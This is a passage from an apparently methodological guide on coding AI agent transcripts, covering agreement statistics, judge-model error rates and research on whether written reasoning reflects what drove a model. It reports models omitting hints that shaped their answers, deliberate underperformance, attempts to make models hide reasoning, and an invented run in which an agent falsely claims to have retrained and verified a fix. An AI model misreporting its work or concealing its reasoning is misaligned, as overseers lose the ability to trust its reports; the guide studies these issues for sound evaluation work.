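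A judge model also needs to be tested on transcripts that were not used to tune its instructions. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 score interviews with maths teachers from 0 to 2 on four themes. With the final instructions, it matched the experts' scores 90% of the time on the five transcripts used for tuning, but only 76% on 60 new ones. Chance could explain part of the drop, since the five transcripts contain only 20 scores.

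### Boundaries before codes

Two coders can disagree about where a segment starts or how to label it, and a single agreement score doesn't separate the two. To measure agreement on boundaries, the evaluator lists every place where a boundary could go and compares the coders' choices at each one.

Suppose two coders divide a run of 60 turns into phases. A new phase could start at any of 59 places. Each coder marks six of them, and four of the marks coincide. The coders agree at 55 of the 59 places, or 93%, mainly because neither marked a boundary at 51 of them. Only two thirds of each coder's boundaries match the other's, which is the more useful figure. The evaluator may want to count boundaries one turn apart as matches, but should decide this before looking at the results.

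Once the coders have settled the boundaries, both can code the same segments, and any remaining disagreement is about the codes. Some procedures make it difficult to separate disagreements about boundaries from disagreements about codes. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning Think-Aloud Protocol*, Ren, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe coders who divided students' speech into the smallest pieces that made sense alone, then merged neighbouring pieces with the same code. Under this rule, coders who disagree about a code can also end up with different boundaries. Evaluators of agents face this problem mainly when they code phases.

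### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percentage agreement* is the share of segments to which two coders gave the same code. It is easy to understand, and it works well when coders would rarely match by guessing, such as when they record which of 50 commands the agent ran. It can mislead when there are few codes or when one code is much more common than the others, because even careless coders will then often agree.

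*Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa suits two coders who have both coded every segment. For ordered scores such as 0, 1 and 2, a *weighted* kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

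*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, with ordered or unordered codes, and with missing data. That makes it the better choice if five people each code some of the transcripts and only some pairs of coders have transcripts in common. It estimates chance agreement from all the coders' pooled codes.

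Here are two invented codes that two coders each applied to 100 segments.

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

For the common code, each coder says yes to half of the segments. For the rare one, each says yes to a tenth.

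```
Common code:  chance = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50
              kappa  = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

Rare code:    chance = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82
              kappa  = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44
```

### Rare codes and fixed cut-offs

The coders disagree on ten segments in both cases, but that many disagreements matter more when the code is rare. Two people who each say no 90% of the time would agree on 82% of segments by chance, which leaves only 18 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. Ten disagreements remove more than half of that.

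Some researchers regard this as a flaw in kappa and report a *prevalence-adjusted* version, which sets chance agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no code. The adjusted kappa is 0.80 for both codes above, which seems too high for the rare one. When one coder says yes to the rare code, the other agrees only half of the time, compared with 90% of the time for the common code. That is a serious weakness if the evaluator's claim is about how often the rare thing happens, and the adjusted figure doesn't show it.

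Nepal and colleagues report both versions. Their code "challenge", for turns in which the chatbot raised a doubt that the participant had not mentioned, had a kappa of 0.34 and an adjusted kappa of 0.86. These figures imply that the coders agreed on 93 of the 100 turns, but that in about 91 of those neither coder saw a challenge. At least one coder saw a challenge in about nine turns, and both did in only about two of them.

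Kappa is also unstable with so few positive cases. In Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 93% of the 60 transcripts for one maths theme, with a kappa of 0.20. When the researchers ran the model ten times and took the most frequent score, kappa rose to 0.49 and agreement to 97%, a net gain of two transcripts.

By a widely used convention, any kappa above about 0.6 is "substantial", and many projects use that threshold as a pass mark. The common code above would pass and the rare one would fail, although the coders made the same number of mistakes on both. A judge model could also pass with 0.80 overall while making nearly all of its errors in favour of one agent, which would ruin a comparison between agents. It is better to publish the four counts for each code, give an interval for whichever statistic the evaluator chooses, and decide how much error is acceptable for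 the claim being made.

### Models as coders of speech and chat

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to automating the drawing of Newell and Simon's graphs. They recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they tried to make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the number combinations the person considered. A program checked the graphs for errors such as wrong sums and returned them for correction up to five times. This produced graphs for 4,947 attempts.

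Kappa doesn't suit graphs, so the researchers measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's, relative to the size of the graphs. Two of them coded 50 attempts by hand. All seven language models they tested agreed with the two people significantly less than the people agreed with each other, though the best models came fairly close. The hand coding took 8 hours and 15 minutes, and at that rate the whole set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole set in under two hours for $74. Saving that much time seems worth the lower agreement in a study of general patterns in thousands of attempts, but relying on a model would be riskier for grading one person's attempt.

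Ren and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on six codes for how students manage their own learning. Models had to decide whether a code applied to each of 600 remarks, half of which were positive examples, so guessing would have scored 50%. They were right 78% of the time for remarks from a maths task, but only 56% for a biology task. The largest gap was for remarks in which students recognized that they did not understand something (85% in maths against 53% in biology). Maths students tended to say "I'm confused" or "I have no idea", while biology students expressed their doubts in terms of the subject matter, for instance by saying that they were using an example to guess which gene variant was dominant. Adding information about the task or the course to the instructions made no significant difference.

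*Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares human and model coding of chats from five group tasks, with about 1,500 turns from each. The table shows Cohen's kappa between two human coders, and between the more expert of them and GPT-4o.

| Task | Coding scheme | Two people | Expert and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
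| Condensation (science) | First | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Volcanoes (science) | First | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Negotiation | Second | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Letters to numbers | Second | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Choosing an apartment | Second | 0.68 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o did about as well as the second person, or better, on the three tasks with the second scheme. Hao and colleagues think the scheme explains this, because its developers drew on real chats as well as theory, while the first scheme came mainly from theory. The second scheme's codes, such as "eliciting information" and "sharing information", also look easier to recognize. But Hao and colleagues did not use both schemes on any one task, so the difference could come from the tasks. Scientific vocabulary explains only part of the difference, since GPT-4o also did worse than the people on turns without it. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, were no better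 than GPT-4o overall.

### Longer transcripts

An agent's run is much longer than a chat turn, and length seems to affect scoring accuracy even among short transcripts. The transcripts in Tang and colleagues' study averaged only about 170 tokens. With the refined instructions, those that GPT-4.1 scored correctly on all four themes averaged 108 tokens, and the others averaged 200.

In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score transcripts that are closer to an agent's run. ADOS-2 is a standard observation session for assessing autism, after which a clinician scores the child's behaviour. The model scored eight aspects of speech from 0 to 2, using automatic transcripts of 40 children's sessions. Its weighted kappa against the clinicians was between 0.22 and 0.30, depending on the method. No second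 clinician scored the sessions, so it is not clear how much better a person would have done.

The researchers also tested the common practice of giving a judge model examples scored by experts. Its agreement with the clinicians was 0.25 when the example scores were correct and 0.23 when they were all wrong. The wrong scores changed about a third of the model's answers, but the correct ones did not bring its answers any closer to the clinicians'. An evaluator who adds expert examples to a judge's instructions could run the same check with little effort.

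Much of the error came from scores bunched in the middle. The model gave 37 of the 40 children a score of 1 for how well they responded to others. The probabilities it assigned to each score ranked the children better than its final scores did, and recalibrating those probabilities across the whole group raised agreement to 0.46. Recalibration improved a second, larger model less, and the researchers tried it only after they had seen the first results.

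Splitting a long transcript and scoring the parts can improve accuracy, but not always. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-4.1 spotted refusals more reliably one message at a time. Lin and colleagues got mixed results with artificial sessions. Splitting helped when a session contained a lot of contradictory behaviour (0.59 against at most 0.32), but under more realistic conditions it did worse than recalibrated scoring of the whole transcript (at best 0.31 against about 0.5). These findings are compatible, because one message can contain a whole refusal but is too short to show how a child typically behaves.

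### Judges that agree and are wrong

A judge model that gives the same label every time, as Claude Opus 4.7 mostly did in Transect, is stable but not necessarily correct. Taking the majority of repeated answers removes random errors, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats in most of them. When Tang and colleagues took the majority of ten answers, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.53 with the refined instructions but fell from 0.43 to 0.37 with the original ones.

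Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models judge whether the invented report from Run B is accurate, without seeing the rest of the transcript. The report is well written and a changed library version is a plausible cause, so all three wrongly call it accurate, with perfect agreement.

Disagreement between judges is more informative. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes judges that received the same material and definitions but disagreed about the detailed causes of failures. Either some of their labels were wrong or the definitions allowed more than one answer. The second is a real possibility, because *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts disagree substantially about which step caused a failure, and that repeated answers from GPT-5.1 vary similarly. A judge that always named the same step would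 look more reliable, but its answers would hide the ambiguity of the case.

An agreement figure also does not show whether coders disagree at random or in a consistent direction. If a judge model always scores one point below a person on a scale from 1 to 5, the two never agree exactly, yet they rank every run in the same order. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the AI Security Institute, separate the two kinds of disagreement with a regression:

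```
score = average + grader effect + agent effect + item effect
        + (grader × agent) + (grader × item)
```

This form is simplified, since the actual model predicts the probability of each possible score. The grader effect shows whether a grader is stricter or more lenient than the others. The grader × agent term shows whether a grader favours a particular agent, for example one built on the same language model as the grader. The grader × item term shows whether graders differ on certain tasks. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

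In the paper's example, alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest that the coding was useless. Subtracting each grader's general strictness made alpha much higher, so most of the disagreement had come from a consistent difference between people and models. All the data are simulated, so the paper shows that the method can find a bias built into the data, but not how large such biases are in practice.

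*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which agents respond to computer break-ins, compared the scores of three judge models with those of a security expert. The judges differed in strictness but did not noticeably favour agents from their own model families. The expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores, and the two differed by at most one point on 98% of them. This is encouraging, but on a short scale even careless graders would often come within a point of each other.

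### Reliability on agents' runs

The most detailed comparison is *AgentRewardBench* by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025). Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents that used websites, and recorded whether each run succeeded, risked unwanted side effects or went round in circles. A second expert relabelled some of the runs and agreed about success 89.3% of the time. (This is a plain percentage, so chance accounts for part of it.)

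The researchers then tested 12 judge models. A judge's *precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and its *recall* is the share of true cases that it flags. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the judge's flag count to the true number of cases.

| What the grader looked for | Grader | Precision | Recall | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | GPT-4o | 70% | 83% | 1.2 |
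| Success | The benchmarks' own rules | 84% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Side effects | GPT-4o mini | 7% | 71% | 9.8 |
| Repetition | GPT-4o mini | 79% | 46% | 0.6 |

A raw count from GPT-4o mini would overstate side effects almost tenfold and understate repetition by about 40%. The benchmarks' own rules were no better at judging success, because they rejected many runs that the experts accepted. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but any judge with a modest false-alarm rate will have low precision on rare events.

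This problem doesn't show up in tests with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In one of Ren and colleagues' conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly flagged 24 of 25 maths remarks that expressed confusion and wrongly flagged 3 of 25 that didn't, so 89% of its flags were right. If 2% of remarks expressed confusion, only 14% of its flags would be right at the same error rates.

Agreement on why a run failed varies widely. MAST is a scheme of 14 failure types for multi-agent systems. The blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* reports that three experts revised the scheme until their kappa reached 0.88. A judge model later matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The 0.88 comes from 15 transcripts, and the experts had developed the scheme together, so new coders may agree less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts coded whether agents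 had properly grounded what they told each other, and their agreement was only 0.40 on a multi-coder version of kappa. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested judge models on whole debates between agents. The models sometimes identified broad categories of failure but were poor at identifying specific ones, which required tracing an error to a particular turn and checking whether a later turn had repaired it.

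### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its count. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 1,000 invented runs for a false statement in the final report. It has a *sensitivity* of 0.80 (another name for recall), so it catches 80% of the false reports. Its *specificity* is 0.95, so it correctly leaves 95% of the accurate reports alone and flags the other 5%. The flagged runs are a mixture of both kinds:

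```
flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

true rate    = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
             = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)
             = 0.07 / 0.75
             = 9.3%
```

About 93 of the reports are therefore false. The judge catches about 75 of them and wrongly flags about 45 accurate reports, so it flags about 120 runs in total. The correction gives a more accurate estimate of the rate, but someone still has to read the 120 runs to find out which flags are right.

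To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some flagged and some unflagged runs. If they check only the flagged runs, they learn the judge's precision but not how many false reports it missed. Estimating specificity takes an especially large sample when the behaviour is rare. If the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 accurate reports, 5 of which the judge flagged, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected rate could then be from about 1% to 13%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. With 1,000 accurate reports, the range narrows to about 7% to 11%.

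The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones. A judge might miss more false statements in one agent's long reports than in another's short ones. To compare two agents, the evaluator should measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

### Codes that models apply as well as people

Nepal and colleagues used a different model for different codes. Before looking at any results, they decided to accept a model for a code only if its kappa against an answer key was no more than 0.05 below the kappa between the two people. These are six of the twelve codes, with the model they chose for each:

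| Code | Two people | Model and answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an open question | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Asks a closed question | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Praises or reassures | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Gives advice | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Challenges the participant | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Participant reaches an insight | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The models did not necessarily code better than the people, because the answer key contained only the turns on which both people had agreed. This removes the hardest cases and raises the models' figures. The 0.85 for challenges is probably also based on very few positive examples. But the table suggests that models can handle codes that depend only on the words of a short passage. A mid-priced model was good enough for ten of the twelve codes. The researchers needed a stronger model for the other two, challenges and insights, where the coder has to work out who first had an idea.

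The comparisons with chats and learning tasks show the same pattern. Models do about as well as people when a code has a clear sign in the text, such as a request for information or an explicit "I'm confused". They do worse when the sign is implicit or spread over a long transcript, or when the code requires a judgement about causes. Many of these tests used models from 2024, so current models probably have different limits. The evaluator should therefore test the current judge on each code instead of relying on an overall figure.

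For the invented task, a judge model could reasonably code M1 and M2 after people have checked a sample, because it only has to find a printed accuracy. M3 is harder because the judge has to connect a tool result with what the agent did next, so the evaluator should ask it to quote both passages and have a person read any run where the two don't clearly fit. People should decide whether the agent worked out the leak for itself or took the idea from a file in the folder. One expert might say Run B went wrong in the final report, and another might say it went wrong in an earlier note where the agent first mentioned the library version. If they still disagree after discussing it, the evaluator should publish both readings.

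## Checking whether the transcript reflects the process behind it

Coders can all agree about a transcript and still be wrong about the agent, because they all read the same text. For instance, in the invented run that passed, they might all conclude that the agent compared the files because it suspected an overlap, but the order of those two steps does not establish this. *Faithfulness* is how far a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer or action. Some codes depend heavily on faithfulness and others not at all, so the evaluator should find out how much each code depends on it before deciding what to check.

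### Three ways a transcript can mislead

Transcripts are sometimes incomplete. The model's provider may hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary, and the scaffold may fail to log an event, such as a restart or a background job finishing.

Sometimes the reasoning omits something that mattered. Suppose the agent in the invented task opens a file of notes in which an earlier user mentions duplicated images, then compares the folders without mentioning the notes in its reasoning. A coder who reads only the reasoning would credit the agent with an idea it took from the earlier user.

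The agent also sometimes gives a reason that made no difference to what it did. It might write that it is comparing the folders because the model does equally well on training and test images. If it compares the folders at this point in nearly every run, whatever the accuracies are, something else led to the comparison.

Fuller logging helps only with an incomplete record. Omissions and false reasons need other checks, and false reasons tend to do more damage. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) likewise usually consider invented thoughts more serious than missing ones when people think aloud, because researchers analyse the invented ones as if they were real.

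### What people can report about themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

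They also cite an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach together. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. The person then typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported this hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one solve the problem. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

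Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions with a plausible theory about what causes what. In another of their studies, students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

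Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies were a poor test of what people remember. The questions often came too late, or asked people why they had behaved differently from a group in another condition, a comparison they had not made at the time. In Maier's experiment, the only people who failed to report the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step.

Reports that people make during a task reflect the process much better. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Guessing could explain why an earlier version of the experiment seemed to show the opposite. In that version, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time. Because there were only two piles, someone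 who knew the answer on 44% of trials and guessed on the rest would also place 72% correctly.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and many of their intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon accept that reports leave things out, and they quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a protocol relatively reliable only for what it contains. On either view, "named an overlap as a possible cause" is a safer code than "compared the files because it suspected an overlap".

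Researchers also disagree about whether thinking aloud changes how well people perform. Russo and colleagues had 24 students work on four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers. It had no significant effect on anagrams or picture puzzles. The gamble result is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's theory, because the task met the theory's conditions under which speaking should leave thinking unchanged.

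Fox, Ericsson and Best later combined 94 studies in a meta-analysis (2011). According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that plain thinking aloud did not change performance, while having to explain one's thoughts improved it. This supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction between saying a thought and explaining it. But an average can hide opposite effects on different tasks, and the review notes that the effect may depend on the task. Probably the most useful lesson from the debate is Russo and colleagues' advice to check validity by experiment instead of relying on a theory to guarantee it.

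### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model's reasoning trace can be more informative than speech because it feeds into whatever the model writes next. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without intermediate results, it has to write them down somewhere. On an easy problem, the model may already have the answer, and then the trace can contain almost anything without affecting the result.

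Training also shapes the text. If a model was rewarded for reasoning that a scorer rated highly, it may write that kind of reasoning whether or not it reflects how the model did the work.

Researchers can do experiments on models that they could never do on people. Maier, for example, could not return a participant to the state they were in before the cord moved. With a model, researchers can run the same question a hundred times with one sentence changed, or delete half of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there.

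### Adding a hint

The most common test of faithfulness resembles Maier's experiment. The researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, but some answers change by chance, so the researcher needs repeated runs. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

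Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they built sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention it. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

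*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. Anthropic used similar tests in the safety reports for its own models. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another was the code for a supposed grading function that accepted only A.

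How serious an omission is depends on what the evaluator expects from the text. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Many parts of a model compute at once, so any step-by-step account in words has to leave much of the computation out. For some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. They also found that models mention hints much more often when allowed to produce more text.

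This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false. It is less useful to an evaluator who wants to credit the agent with a diagnosis, because an agent that took the idea from a file of notes without saying so did not make the diagnosis, even if the rest of its reasoning is honest.

The record available to the evaluator also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read.

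| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader of the reasoning would therefore find the hint mentioned in about 88% of the cases, and a reader of the answer alone in about 33%. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness here comes from an incomplete record. The difference from Anthropic's result could be due to the models, the hints or the rule for what counts as a mention, so neither result gives a general rate of faithfulness.

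### Cutting, altering and resampling the reasoning

A hint test shows whether a model mentions one known influence. To find out whether the written reasoning has any effect, researchers have to interfere with it. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). *Lie to Me* (2026) lists three of their interventions:

- They cut the reasoning short. If the model gives the same answer anyway, it did not need the missing part.
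- They inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably was not relying on that step.
- They paraphrased the reasoning. If the answer changes, something about the exact wording mattered that a reader would not see in the meaning.

These tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is true. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than others in its family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion. This is plausibly because small models gain little from writing out their reasoning, while large ones can often do without it. A large model that can answer without the text would get a low faithfulness score even if the text explained the answer correctly.

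*Resampling* tests whether a particular sentence affected what the agent did next. Suppose the invented agent wrote that the sets might overlap and then compared the folders. The evaluator restores the run to the point just before that sentence, lets the agent continue 50 times, and then does the same from just after the sentence. If the agent soon compares the folders in 46 of the runs with the sentence and 43 of the runs without it, the sentence made little difference. If the counts are 46 and 12, the sentence probably mattered.

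After the evaluator removes a sentence, the agent may write the same thought again in other words. The evaluator should therefore set aside the runs in which the idea comes back and examine the rest. These runs may be unusual in other ways, so the comparison is not quite fair. For agents, the evaluator also has to restore the files, the installed software and the remaining budget, as in the milestone method. This makes resampling too much work for routine coding of transcripts, but reasonable for the one or two sentences on which a published claim depends.

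### When a task requires written reasoning

Hints such as "the answer is A" are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examined harder hints. METR first repeated one of Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got the same results within the margin of error. It then made two main changes.

METR replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that a model could not easily guess the answer. It kept only problems that the model failed in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange that gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. For each clue, METR estimated how much probability the model gave to the right answer without any written reasoning. If this was 1% or less,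 METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

The results depend on the definition of faithfulness. A *strict* definition requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. A *relaxed* one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step, even if the model misdescribes where the steps came from. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that says it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, meets only the relaxed definition. A model that shows no steps and attributes 23 to divine inspiration meets neither.

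The models were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even with complex clues, but they were almost always faithful by the relaxed one. METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs among 21,272 with clues that required written reasoning, and it thinks it may have mislabelled those.

METR also gave the reasoning to a judge model that had not seen the clue and asked it whether the solver had used a clue. The judge caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It did nearly as well when the clue was trivial, so reasoning can reveal a shortcut even when the reasoning doesn't state it. But at these error rates, if only 1% of runs used a clue, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

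This is good evidence that difficult reasoning tends to show in the transcript, but the setting was favourable. METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often. METR also tried to make the models hide their reasoning, including through 119 hours of work by expert prompters, and it considers its results robust to modest pressure of this kind. The models date from 2025, and stronger models can do more without writing, so a clue that required written reasoning then may not require it now.

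For the invented task, the result suggests that an agent is unlikely to work out the consequences of 1,368 duplicated images without leaving some sign of it in the transcript. It gives much less reason to expect a sign of a small influence, such as a remark in a file that pointed the agent towards the right folder.

### Do agents do what they write?

A coder also needs to know whether an agent's actions match its stated intentions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable action for every decision. Wang checked separately whether the agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent then carries out that decision.

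In Wang's study, agents nearly always carried out their stated decisions. When they had to state the decision after a fixed label, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent contradiction rates were 26.4% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected, so crude coding of intentions can make an agent look unfaithful when it isn't.

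The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Claude estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It correctly restated a rule under which it should raise, but it called, which is more cautious. All but one of the 218 such contradictions erred on the side of caution. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, the contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Something other than the stated rule, perhaps a general tendency to hedge, evidently influenced many of these choices. The pattern may not hold for other models, since such contradictions made up a third of the errors Wang could interpret in Claude's play but only 8% in DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

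Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied longer plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had three models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether all the planned steps it could score appeared in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept to the plan, range across models |
|---|---|
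| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 kept to 48% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with eight to ten steps. Some of this drop is expected, because missing one step counts as not following the plan. An agent that carried out each step 85% of the time would complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time.

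Abandoning a plan is not necessarily a mistake. An agent that plans to check the library versions but then finds 1,368 duplicates has a good reason to skip that check. But Oota and colleagues show that a coder who treats a planned step as completed will often be wrong.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Another way to check written reasoning is to compare it with what happens inside the model. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions in plain language about their own activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs.

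An outside evaluator usually has no access to a commercial model's activations. Even with access, the evaluator would still need to validate the text that such a tool produces. If that text described the invented agent as "thinking about duplicates" before it opened the folders, the description would be a useful lead for a resampling test but would not yet justify credit.

### How much faithfulness each code needs

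Many codes for agents describe files and actions, so doubts about whether the written reasoning is faithful hardly affect them. The table lists the codes in order of how much they depend on that faithfulness, starting with those that depend on it least.

| Type of code | Example from the invented task | Faithfulness needed | Practical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone in the environment | No image is in both folders, and a usable test set remains (M4) | None | Inspect the final folders with a program |
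| Pattern of actions | The agent repeats a failing command | Little | Compare the calls and results, and check the log for gaps |
| Stated plan | "Next I'll compare the files" | Some | Find the matching call, or the result that made it unnecessary |
| Stated motive | The agent compared the files *because* it suspected an overlap | Most | Remove the supposed reason and resample from that point |

Whether an agent reached a milestone in the environment doesn't depend on what it wrote. But an agent might deliberately underperform, so missing a milestone is weaker evidence of inability than reaching one is of ability.

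Coding patterns of actions relies slightly on the transcript being faithful when the labels include a purpose. "Ran the same command five times" describes only what the agent did, but "kept trying to install the library" assumes that the agent's aim was to install it. The quality code "early test" relies fairly little on faithfulness, since a check only has to have been able to rule out a likely cause. M3 relies on it slightly more, because the agent must name the overlap as the cause or act on it. The coder can see from the transcript that the agent did so, but not where the idea came from. If the claim is about independent diagnosis, the evaluator should also search the files the agent opened for anything that reveals the answer.

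Evaluators can often replace a claim about an agent's motive with a description that is easier to check. For example, "compared the files because it suspected an overlap" can become "named an overlap as a possible cause, then ran a check that could rule it out". The second description supports nearly all the same claims about debugging skill. Some safety claims do depend on motive, such as the claim that an agent altered a test file to deceive its users. For these, a single sentence of reasoning is poor evidence for or against the motive, and the evaluator should be prepared to run an experiment.

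### Checking a claimed verification

An agent can easily say it has checked its work when it hasn't, and a scorer may be tempted to believe it. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents in a live system had declared complete, and four failed. Ten fixes are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is reason enough to verify such claims.

An agent's tone doesn't show whether its claims are supported. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but also made three unsupported claims about the study's design, all with the same confidence. It admitted inventing the claims when the researcher challenged it, but the admission is weak evidence because a model may also agree with a challenge that is wrong. The researcher settled the question by checking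 the source documents.

Run C, another invented run of the data-leak task, illustrates how an evaluator might handle such a claim. The agent reaches M1 to M4 and then starts to retrain the model. In its report, it names the leak and writes, "I retrained with the same settings, and accuracy fell from 94% to 81%, which confirms the repair." The answer key requires only the cause and an accuracy close to 81%, so the grader passes the run.

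The evaluator first splits the sentence into claims that a log could support: the agent retrained the model, kept the settings, and measured 81% afterwards. Then the evaluator looks for the call and result behind each claim. In the log, `train.py` hit a time limit, and the agent never ran `evaluate.py` again. The 81% figure was already in the instruction.

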